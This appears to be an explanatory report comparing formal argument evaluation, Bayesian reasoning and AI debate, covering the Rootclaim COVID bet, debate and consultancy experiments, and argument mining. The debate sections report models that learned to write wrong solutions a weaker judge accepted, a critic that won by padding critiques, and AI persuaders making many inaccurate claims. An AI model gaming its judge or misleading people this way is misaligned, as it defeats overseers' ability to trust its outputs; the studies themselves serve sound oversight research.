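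This account also explains why arguments of the same form can differ in quality. An example is the argument from ignorance that a drug is safe because nobody saw toxic effects when testing it. Suppose the test reveals toxic effects in 80% of toxic drugs and, by mistake, in 5% of safe ones. A clean result is then 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 times as likely for a safe drug as for a toxic one, and raises the probability that the drug is safe from 50% to 83%. If the test catches only 10% of toxic drugs, the ratio is 0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.06, and the same result raises the probability only to 51%. Hahn and Oaksford think "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a bad argument for a similar reason. Our tests are poor at detecting ghosts, and most of us already doubted that ghosts existed.

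"God exists, because God exists" is deductively valid but has no force, because anyone who doubts the conclusion doubts the premise equally. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) develops this probabilistic approach to begging the question and other traditional fallacies. Hahn, Harris and Corner argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that the approach can also account for the reliability of sources. For example, a witness who would tell the same story whether or not it was true provides a likelihood ratio of 1.

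Probabilities also treat long arguments differently from the "weakest link" method in ASPIC+. Hahn and Oaksford discuss a related principle, Theophrastus' rule, which says a deduced conclusion is never weaker than the weakest step leading to it. The philosophers Douglas Walton and John Pollock saw the rule as a reason to look beyond probability. But if an argument needs ten independent premises, each with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all are true is only about 0.35, and the argument guarantees its conclusion no more than that. Theophrastus' rule would give the conclusion 0.9, which seems far too generous.

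### Five copies of one objection

Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporter with a strength of 0.8 and one attacker with a strength of 0.3. DF-QuAD gives the claim a final strength of 0.75. Now suppose a language model, asked for more objections, rewords the same one four times and scores each version 0.3. DF-QuAD combines the five attackers as follows:

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.832

The attackers now slightly outweigh the supporter, and the claim's score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.832 − 0.8) = 0.484. This changes the verdict from "true" to "false", although nobody has made a new point. The drop is larger under the quadratic energy model, from 0.60 to 0.34.

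DF-QuAD combines attackers using the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. If five such events each have a probability of 0.3, the result is 0.832. DF-QuAD therefore treats the attackers as if each had an independent chance of being right, though its users never have to state this assumption. If the attackers are five copies of one objection, they are all right or all wrong together, so the chance that at least one is right is still 0.3.

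A Bayesian would ask how much each version of the objection adds for someone who has already heard the others. Suppose the claim starts at even odds, the supporting evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 in its favor, and the objection has a ratio of 1.5 against it. The supporting evidence and a single objection give a probability of 73%. Five independent objections of that strength would reduce it to about 35%. But once someone has made an objection, a copy is equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 73%.

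A system could delete exact duplicates first, but partial overlap is harder to deal with. The 95 cohort studies that Carr and colleagues pooled are distinct, but if they all count sick quitters as abstainers, they share an error that adding more such studies doesn't correct. DF-QuAD has a score for each argument but no way to record how far two arguments overlap. A user could lower some of the scores, but the rule doesn't specify by how much. Bayes' theorem does specify what to estimate, which is the probability of each result given the results already counted. Someone still has to estimate it, and a Bayesian who multiplies five ratios without adjusting for overlap counts the shared evidence more than once, as DF-QuAD does.

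### Two ways of adding probabilities to a graph

Some researchers add probabilities to the graph of attacks. In the constellations approach, the uncertainty is about which arguments and attacks belong in the graph. *Notes on Formal Argumentation Theory* (Chen, 2025) defines a probabilistic argumentation framework as an ordinary AF with a function *P* that gives each argument a probability above 0 and no higher than 1. This is the probability that the argument is a justified point and should appear in the graph. Each selection of arguments, together with the attacks among them, is a "possible world". A computer can find the extensions in every world and add up the probabilities of the worlds that accept a given argument.

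In one version of the graph for the alcohol dispute, E, the objection to the genetic studies, attacks D, and D does not attack back. Suppose A, B, C and D certainly belong in this graph, E belongs with probability 0.6, and G, the argument that many self-described lifetime abstainers are former drinkers, belongs with probability 0.3. There are then four possible worlds.

| Uncertain arguments present | Probability | Grounded extension |
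|---|---|---|
| E and G | 0.18 | {B, E, G} |
| E only | 0.42 | {A, C, E} |
| G only | 0.12 | {B, D, G} |
| neither | 0.28 | {C, D} |

A, the case for protection, is accepted only in the second world, so its probability of acceptance is 0.42. The same method can handle doubts about whether an arrow belongs in the graph. In the original graph, without G, someone who is 70% sure that D does not attack E should be 70% sure that A belongs in the grounded extension.

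These figures are the probabilities that A survives the objections, not that drinking protects the heart. An unattacked argument that certainly belongs in the graph is accepted with probability 1 even if its conclusion is false. The calculation also assumes independence, which is part of Chen's definition. It multiplies 0.6 by 0.7 to get 0.42, although a reader who is suspicious of medical studies in general may be inclined to accept both E and G.

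In the epistemic approach, the graph is fixed and the probabilities are a person's degrees of belief in the arguments. Believing an argument here means thinking that its premises are true and that they support its conclusion. Attacks limit which degrees of belief are consistent. If a person never accepts two conflicting arguments at once, their degrees of belief in the two cannot add up to more than 1. Someone who gives the genetic studies 0.7 can therefore give the case for protection anything from 0 to 0.3. The epistemic approach is closer to Hahn and Oaksford's because its numbers are beliefs, but it can only check whether those beliefs are consistent, not work out what they should be.

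### Where the numbers come from

Critics of the Bayesian account object that people rarely have exact probabilities for their premises. Hahn and Oaksford reply that probabilities exist to express uncertainty, and that people can choose how finely to state them. Someone could use only five values, from 0.1 for "very unlikely" to 0.9 for "almost certain", or give a range. A sensitivity analysis then shows how much the imprecision affects the conclusion. In the drinking example, suppose the cohort studies' likelihood ratio is between 2 and 8 in favour and the genetic studies' ratio is between 1.5 and 6 against. The probability that drinking protects the heart then lies between 25% and 84%, a range that reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to help a patient much.

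Language models can supply a probability for any claim, but those probabilities may be inconsistent. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested this on claims whose truth was uncertain, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. They paired each claim with its negation, a more specific version and a more general one. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 100%, and the more specific version should be less probable than the original.

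They tested seven models, using 400 claims for most of them and 100 for GPT-4o. When they asked GPT-4o directly, its probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to more than 10 points above or below 100% in 59% of cases. The average rate across the seven models was 72%. GPT-4o gave the more specific version of a claim a lower probability in only 66% of pairs, though this test was rather harsh because it counted ties as failures. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

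ArgLLMs were not much more consistent. With GPT-4o, the strengths they gave a claim and its negation added up to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1 in 61% of cases. The inconsistency arises because the language model writes and scores a new set of arguments for the negation. DF-QuAD does not cause it, because if someone swaps the supporters and attackers in a claim's graph and replaces the claim's base score with 1 minus that score, the old and new final strengths always add up to 1.

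Inconsistent probabilities can be costly. If a model gives both a claim and its negation 60%, someone who trusts it would pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and 60 cents for the opposite bet. They would spend $1.20 and get back only $1, whether or not the claim was true. *Are language models rational?* (2024) questions whether it makes sense to ask how strongly a language model believes something. A user could treat the numbers as instrument readings instead of beliefs, but these two readings would still be faulty. A Bayesian can at least detect the fault. The argument scores in an ArgLLM come from the same kind of prompt, but no rule of DF-QuAD would reveal a conflict between them.

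### The Rootclaim debate

The Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf developed Rootclaim, a method of applying Bayes' theorem to disputed questions, and offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. One was that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer with no public profile, took the bet and argued that the virus had passed to people from animals at the city's Huanan market. After 15 hours of debate, both judges, who had relevant scientific training, decided in favour of Miller. The blogger Scott Alexander describes the contest in *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024).

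Wilf, Miller, the two judges and two viewers (Alexander and Daniel Filan) all made Bayesian calculations. The odds below come from a reader's summary that Alexander quotes in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* (2024).

| Analyst | Approximate odds |
|---|---|
| Wilf | 500 to 1 for a lab leak |
| Alexander | 16 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Filan | 25 to 1 for a natural origin |
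| Will van Treuren (judge) | 320 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Eric Stansifer (judge) | 1,300 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Miller | 500 billion billion to 1 for a natural origin |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by 23 orders of magnitude, but one of them, Miller's, was not serious. During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to one for a lab leak, to show where the calculation would lead without allowance for human error. Miller responded with a slide that multiplied about twenty small probabilities together. Alexander later apologised for using Wilf's adjusted figures alongside Miller's unadjusted ones. Without Miller's, the estimates still differ by a factor of about 600,000. Even the estimates from the four people who weren't debating differ by a factor of about 80.

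Much of the gap came from one piece of evidence, the cluster of early cases at the market. About one in 10,000 residents of Wuhan was a vendor there. Miller argued that a virus from a laboratory could have surfaced anywhere in the city, so the chance that it would first appear at the market was 1 in 10,000. Wilf replied that several later outbreaks, in places that had been free of COVID, had also begun at seafood markets, so something about such markets must help the virus spread. Wilf put the chance of a first appearance at the market at 1% or more if the virus came from a laboratory, and below 3% if it came from an animal. The cluster therefore favoured a natural origin by a factor of up to 10,000 for Miller and at most about 3 for Wilf. Alexander settled on a factor of 500. Rootclaim calculated that Alexander's own figures would give a lab leak a probability of 94% if the cluster were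 given no weight.

The other large disagreement was about the virus's furin cleavage site, which helps it infect the airways and is not found in any of its known close relatives. Wilf claimed to have grounds for a one-in-a-million chance that the site evolved naturally, but used 1 in 20 to allow for mistakes in the reasoning. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) complained that this caution had backfired, because when the judges could not decide between the two sides, they ended up with something like an average, which Miller's extreme numbers dominated. The judges denied that the calculations had decided the matter. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words about the evidence before attempting a calculation, and doubted that the method was appropriate at all.

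Miller's slide also repeated the mistake made with the five copied objections, treating related evidence as independent. Alexander gives the example of two odd features of the furin site, one of which a scientist would perhaps have chosen with probability 1/10 and the other with probability 1/20. The probability of choosing both is 1/200 only if the choices are independent, and a scientist who was deliberately testing unusual designs might well choose both. Knowing Bayes' theorem does not prevent this error. Alexander's first calculation contained mistakes and put the probability of a natural origin at 99.999%. Alexander planned to ignore that result and keep believing the probability was about 90%.

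Later analyses have not settled the disagreement. In *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, Levin (2025) found that the evidence favoured a lab leak by 14,900 to 1, the product of four factors: 2.3 for the outbreak occurring in China, 20 for it occurring in Wuhan, 27 for the pattern of early cases with no known link to the market, and 12 for the pattern of cases among the market's vendors. The last two, which together favour a lab leak by a factor of 324, come from the early case data that Miller considered strong evidence for the market. In August 2026, Weissman was still disputing, in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, whether the locations of cases show that the virus reached people at the market.

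A colleague asked the statistician Andrew Gelman whether Levin's analysis was sound, and Gelman replied "I don't know" in *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis of the origins of covid?* (2025). Gelman thought the likelihoods were a bigger problem than the starting odds. Analysts have to choose what counts as data, and "lab leak" is not one precise hypothesis. Levin considered the leak of an engineered virus, but a laboratory might also have leaked a natural virus it had collected, in which case the furin site would be no easier to explain than under a natural origin.

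The calculations did show that Wilf and Miller disagreed about how likely a laboratory virus was to surface at a market, and a reader can look for evidence about that. A score between 0 and 1 could have hidden the difference. Starting from even odds, likelihood ratios of 500 and 10,000 give probabilities of 0.998 and 0.9999, and two people using DF-QuAD might both score the market argument 0.99 and think they agreed. Van Treuren, the other judge, thought that Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because people still use intuition to choose which evidence to include and what numbers to give it.

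Alexander suggested that Wilf could show the method is more reliable than that by training five people to use it, giving them difficult questions and seeing whether they independently reached the same answers. If they did, the method would be repeatable, though five people with the same teacher might have learned the same mistakes.

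## The view that open debate in plain language is enough

Some AI safety researchers propose keeping a debate like Rootclaim's but leaving out the calculations. Two AI systems would argue opposite sides of a question in ordinary language, and a person or another model would read the exchange and pick the winner, without graphing the arguments or using an algorithm to compute the verdict.

### The debate game

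*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate between AI agents as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers would train both agents by having them play many such games. A user could then take an agent's opening answer without running a debate, trusting that training had made lying a losing strategy.

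The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues present as something to test. They illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday, to which Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent can say nothing more to change the judge's mind.

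This resembles the discussion game for grounded semantics, but a single win in that game proved little, because the opponent might have played badly. Irving and colleagues hope that training will remove this problem. If Bob is a strong player and had a better objection, Bob would have raised it, so one line of argument is evidence about all the unexplored lines. Similarly, an amateur can guess which of two professional Go players is better by watching them play once.

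A theorem gives this hope some support. Suppose the judge is a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, and Alice wants it to answer "yes" to a question q. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob replies with y, Alice can be sure of winning when

∃x ∀y *H*(q, x, y) = 1

This means that some opening statement survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to this condition. With polynomially many turns, perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes even deciding whether an argument is in every preferred extension.

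A judge who cannot count the primes below a billion can still catch a debater who misstates the number. Suppose Alice gives a wrong total. She must then split it into a count for the lower half of the range and a count for the upper half. At least one of these counts must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then has to split that count in the same way. After about 30 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

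The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs, though no theorem can guarantee such a judge. The assumption about computing power is a problem for the honest side, which may need exponentially many steps to show that a lie is false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed versions of the game in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the liar uses exponentially many.

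Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, it was right 88.9% of the time. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any, and judges of debates in words are rarely so well protected from invented evidence.

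### One adviser or two

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. They assign the adviser the wrong answer about half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. In the debates, they assign each debater a different answer, whereas Irving and colleagues wanted the agents to choose their own.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate and consultancy, which uses a single adviser, with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. Model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less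 accurate. The judges had an important advantage because a tool marked every quotation that really appeared in the story.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat an adviser assigned a side at random on every task. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly.

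### COVID-19 claims and prior beliefs

People have prior opinions about contested claims, but rarely about questions on a story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied this with 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles. The team selected 68 Americans from 650 candidates to act as judges. Half of the judges had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones.

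Each judge first marked a claim true or false and stated their confidence. They then spent three rounds with either two debaters or one adviser, whom they could question, before giving a final answer. GPT-4o played every AI role and had relevant sources to cite. The team analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
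|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that judges' final accuracy was higher with debate than with a single adviser, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the 4.7-point advantage could be due to chance. Debate improved both groups by about seven points, but the advantage differed because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate. When the adviser argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer in 39.5% of sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

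The comparison also depends heavily on how often the adviser is wrong. Across the study's sessions, judges were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. At those rates, an adviser who argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time would have led judges to the right answer more often than debate did. A chatbot that answers factual questions freely may well exceed that 70%. The case for debate is therefore strongest when the user has no idea whether the adviser is reliable, or has reason to think it might deceive them.

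Judges' prior beliefs seem to have mattered less than their confidence. The sceptics started only two to four points behind the mainstream judges, perhaps because someone can distrust official advice about the pandemic and still know that cloth masks are worse than surgical ones. Debate corrected 61.5% of wrong answers from judges who started with low confidence, but only 33.3% from those who started with high confidence. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about people with entrenched opinions than about people who are unsure.

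Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence than consultancy did, where they heard a single adviser. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated probability and truth (lower is better), was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

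### Later tests with people and models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people and a more capable debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners, and recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about them. Each person judged only one debate or consultation.

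Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The improvement after debate is real but less impressive than it looks, because the judges started below the 50% that guessing would give. If the debate had only made them unsure and led them all to guess, they would still have gained almost nine points. Even so, debate did more than the single adviser. The gain was larger, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when Carro and colleagues counted judges' votes in groups and gave confident judges more weight. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

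Results for model judges varied. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it was given the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A model that already answers most questions correctly has less to gain from a debate, and half of each debate supports the wrong answer. Newer models may judge better.

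Debate may be more useful for training models than for answering single questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The trained model's highest accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when a program checked the answers directly.

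In early runs, however, the critic learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. The team had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they concede that this can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle point. They think that without restrictions, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge.

A more capable debater may also be harder to supervise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. For a given skill gap between supervisor and system, debate succeeded most often, but success in all four games fell as the system grew stronger.

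### When persuasion and accuracy separate

Experiments on political persuasion suggest that people are similarly swayed by the number of claims they hear. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, mostly using another model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

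The most persuasive strategy was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Prompting models to do this moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also made the models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this prompt and 78% under the others. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, models made an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the average was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0%, or about one, were inaccurate.

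The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the team told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy apparently fell because the models were producing so many claims. A judge who rewards persuasive speakers may therefore not favour lies, but won't reliably penalise them either.

A defender of debate can fairly reply that these chatbots had no opponent, so they were more like the single adviser than like Alice and Bob. Khan and colleagues found that greater persuasiveness lowered accuracy with a single adviser but raised it in a debate. The political experiments therefore give a reason to have someone argue against the chatbot, but they don't establish whether that would be enough.

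Open debate depends on speakers being able to keep up with each other's claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Each persuader talked with members of the public separately, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Listeners were hardly more likely to think a speaker had lied or made things up when a larger share of the speaker's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, though, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

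Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. In their game, Bob doesn't have to answer all 37 claims, because exposing one of them as misleading should be enough to win. They would have to instruct judges to follow this rule, and they expected some to find it unnatural. A judge who hears one false claim refuted may still believe the other 36.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether having an opponent protects judges from misleading presentation. They wrote debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In some versions, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or information placed early to anchor the judge's view. Across 369 judges, these tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval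 2.9 to 14.2). The team had kept only manipulations that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so jargon that hadn't been selected this way would probably have less effect.

Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the gap, because the truthful side always went first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder. Overall, the judges did hardly better than guessing, even though both sides had to stick to the facts of the story.

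Questions of value are also difficult because nobody can check the verdict against a known answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions and found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. Two copies of one model presumably hold the same positions, so when they debate each other, the copy defending the position they share may always argue more persuasively.

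### What a graph would add and what it would lose

Defenders of formal evaluation object that nobody can see how a judge reached a verdict. A model judge can write out its reasons, but those reasons may not have determined its decision. Freedman and colleagues made the same complaint about chain-of-thought prompting. Human judges may not know what influenced them either. Only 30% of the judges in Liu and colleagues' study could identify which side had used the misleading style. In a graph, jargon can affect the verdict only through an argument's score or an arrow, and a user can find and change both.

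Different judges can also reach different verdicts on the same debate. In Carro and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 read the same debates, but their accuracy afterwards differed by 11 percentage points, so they must have disagreed about at least a tenth of them. An algorithm would always give the same verdict for the same argument graph, regardless of which argument came first.

These objections are weaker if a language model also writes and scores the arguments, as in an ArgLLM. Formal evaluation then only moves the hidden judgement to an earlier step, though it does at least split it into smaller judgements. The number of arguments can also still sway the result, since five copies of one objection can reverse a verdict under DF-QuAD. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model judge or an algorithm is right more often when both have the same arguments.

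Defenders of debate also reply that translating an argument into a graph loses content. A debater can say that Srivatsa and colleagues' reanalysis weakened the case for moderate drinking and raised a new worry about light drinking, and a judge can take in both points. A scored graph can record the weaker case, but it leaves out the worry about light drinking unless someone adds it as a separate argument.

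Irving and colleagues note that people routinely reason with complex concepts "in ways that we cannot formalize", but they list this among their worries about debate, because a judge who does not understand a concept cannot tell which debater is using it correctly. Plain language conveys an argument's content only to a judge who can follow it. A patient might judge a debate about Mendelian randomization no better from the full text than from a graph.

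*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes making the judge's task easier by having the AI systems work together instead of trying to win. They reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check. In the alcohol dispute, one such point is whether the gene variants affect the heart only through drinking, the same premise that ASPIC+ made explicit. A cardiologist could look for evidence about it without first deciding which side had argued better.

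## Does the graph capture the dispute?

An algorithm that evaluates a graph uses only the arguments and arrows in it. Supporters of formal evaluation and of open debate both accept this, but they disagree about whether any person or machine can reliably build a graph that contains what matters in a dispute.

### What one omission does

The alcohol graph leaves A, the claim that moderate drinking protects the heart, undecided. The other arguments concern sick quitters (B), studies that exclude former drinkers (C), the genetic studies (D) and the possibility that the genes affect the heart by other routes (E). If whoever builds the graph forgets E, nothing attacks D, so the iteration stops at *F*(∅) = {C, D} and D defeats A. If they forget D instead, the iteration gives {C, E} and then {A, C, E}, because C defeats B, the only remaining objection to A.

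| Argument left out | Grounded extension | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|
| none | {C} | undecided |
| B | {C} | undecided |
| C | {B} | rejected |
| D | {A, C, E} | accepted |
| E | {C, D} | rejected |

Two careful people who each forget one argument about genetics can therefore reach opposite verdicts, and both verdicts look more definite than the one from the full graph. The result doesn't show that an argument is missing, because the algorithm accepts an unattacked argument whether nobody could find an objection or nobody looked for one. Leaving out any one of the graph's five arrows, except the one from B to A, also changes the verdict on A.

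People who think defensibility is the right test can reply that critics have a duty to raise E. That works if a critic who knows about E takes part. Supporters of debate would rather train an opponent who is rewarded for finding E. The judge in a debate may never hear E either, but a judge who already knows that genes often have several effects can still allow for this, which the algorithm can't do. But a reader can see that E is missing from a graph and add it.

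Some systems omit arguments by design. The ArgLLM prompt limits each side of a claim to one short argument, so sick quitters and the genetic studies cannot appear as separate arguments. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) also reports a flaw in the original prompt. The prompt instructed the model to decline unless the claim had some chance of being true, even when the task was to argue against it, so the model could decline to attack a claim it rated as certainly false. With the wording corrected, GPT-4o mini's accuracy at depth 1 stayed within two points of the earlier results, so the flaw probably had little effect in those tests.

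### How well machines extract arguments

Argument mining systems try to extract the arguments people have already made in writing about a question, instead of generating new ones. Researchers usually evaluate these systems with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a system's findings that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of language models, combines 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks. The mining tasks include finding premises and conclusions in court decisions and deciding whether one part of a student essay attacks or supports another. GPT-4.1 did best of the eleven models, with an average F1 on mining of 0.597 with four worked examples in the prompt and 0.536 with none. The hardest task was marking exactly where each argumentative passage begins and ends. On one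 collection of web texts, GPT-4.1 scored 0.212 on this task, and the best model trained on that collection scored 0.270. These scores understate the models' ability, because a passage that is one word too long counts as a miss. Much more capable models than GPT-4.1 now exist, and in these tests larger models were generally better at mining than smaller ones.

High scores can also mislead, because a model that does well on one dataset may do worse on others. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, trained four models, all of the older BERT type, on sentences that people had labelled as argument or not. They used 17 datasets, training on one at a time and testing on the others. The best scores averaged 0.79 when training and test sentences came from the same dataset. Across different datasets, 97% of the scores were below that average and 62% were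 below 0.65.

Feger and colleagues then deleted words such as "because", "therefore" and "should", along with the punctuation, which removed about half of each sentence. In the tests across datasets, the average scores of the three standard models fell by only 0.02 or less, although the deletions should have made arguments much harder to recognise. These models had apparently learned which topics came up in argumentative sentences rather than what makes a sentence an argument. The score of the fourth model, trained specifically to recognise arguments across topics, fell by 0.05. The datasets also define "argument" differently, so even a model that applied one dataset's definition perfectly would score badly on another dataset.

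Large language models seem to perform better on new material. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) tested models on 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament, which three experts in EU politics had labelled as attack, support or neither. Large reasoning models without special training outperformed smaller models trained on other data.

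Language models still make mistakes that affect verdicts. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026), researchers asked a language model to label the relations between arguments in a set of debates. Of the attacks it reported, 17.75% were between two arguments by the same author. The share fell to 7.17% when the researchers also used the probabilities the model gave to each label. People do sometimes argue against themselves, but the researchers found that the model often relied on superficial similarities in wording. In the drinking example, mislabelling the genetic studies as support instead of attack would raise the claim's DF-QuAD score from 0.575 to 0.98.

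### From parts to whole graphs

Building a whole graph is harder than labelling one pair of arguments, because the errors accumulate. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models, including GPT-5, to build graphs in stages. The system lists the components, picks the main conclusion, looks for whatever supports or attacks it, and then repeats the search for each component it finds. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, it found the right conclusion 92.5% of the time. Among the components it had identified correctly, it found about 81% of the links. Two annotators gave its graphs an average of 2.96 out of 3 for completeness.

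The system scored much lower on two standard datasets. The table compares its F1 for finding which components are linked with that of a system Morio and colleagues published in 2022.

| | System finds the components | System receives the correct components | Morio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of medical trials | 0.208 | 0.515 | 0.397 |
| Student essays | 0.004 | 0.229 | 0.557 |

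The near-zero score on essays is partly due to strict marking, which counts a link only if the system has copied both components exactly. The 0.515 on medical abstracts is more encouraging, and Pirozelli and colleagues describe it as an improvement on Morio's result. But the comparison favours the newer system, because Morio's had to find the components itself. Pirozelli and colleagues also report that the graphs varied considerably from one run to the next.

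A rough calculation shows that such error rates could lead a system to wrongly accept or reject A in the alcohol graph more often than not. Suppose the system has all five arguments, finds each arrow with probability 0.8 and never adds a false one. If the errors are independent, it finds all five arrows with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. One of the arrows matters less than the others, so the chance of the correct verdict on A is slightly higher, at 0.43.

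The method of building the graph can also decide the verdict. Pirozelli and colleagues do not allow loops, so once the system has reached an argument, it can't use that argument again as an attacker. Starting from A, it would reach D before E, so it would record that E attacks D but not that D attacks E, and the grounded extension would accept A. In general, when two arguments attack each other, this method favours the one further from the main claim. The system for parliamentary debates has a similar bias towards later speakers, because an argument can attack only those that came before it.

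### Checking a graph by machine

Developers often ask a second language model to review the graph. Bąba and Chudziak (2026) tested this in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, using 112 short texts whose arguments people had already mapped. The researchers made 404 faulty copies of the graphs, each with a missing field, a duplicate label, a link to a nonexistent item or a circular chain of support. Gemini 3.7 Flash checked every graph three times and caught at least 96% of each kind of fault in one or more checks.

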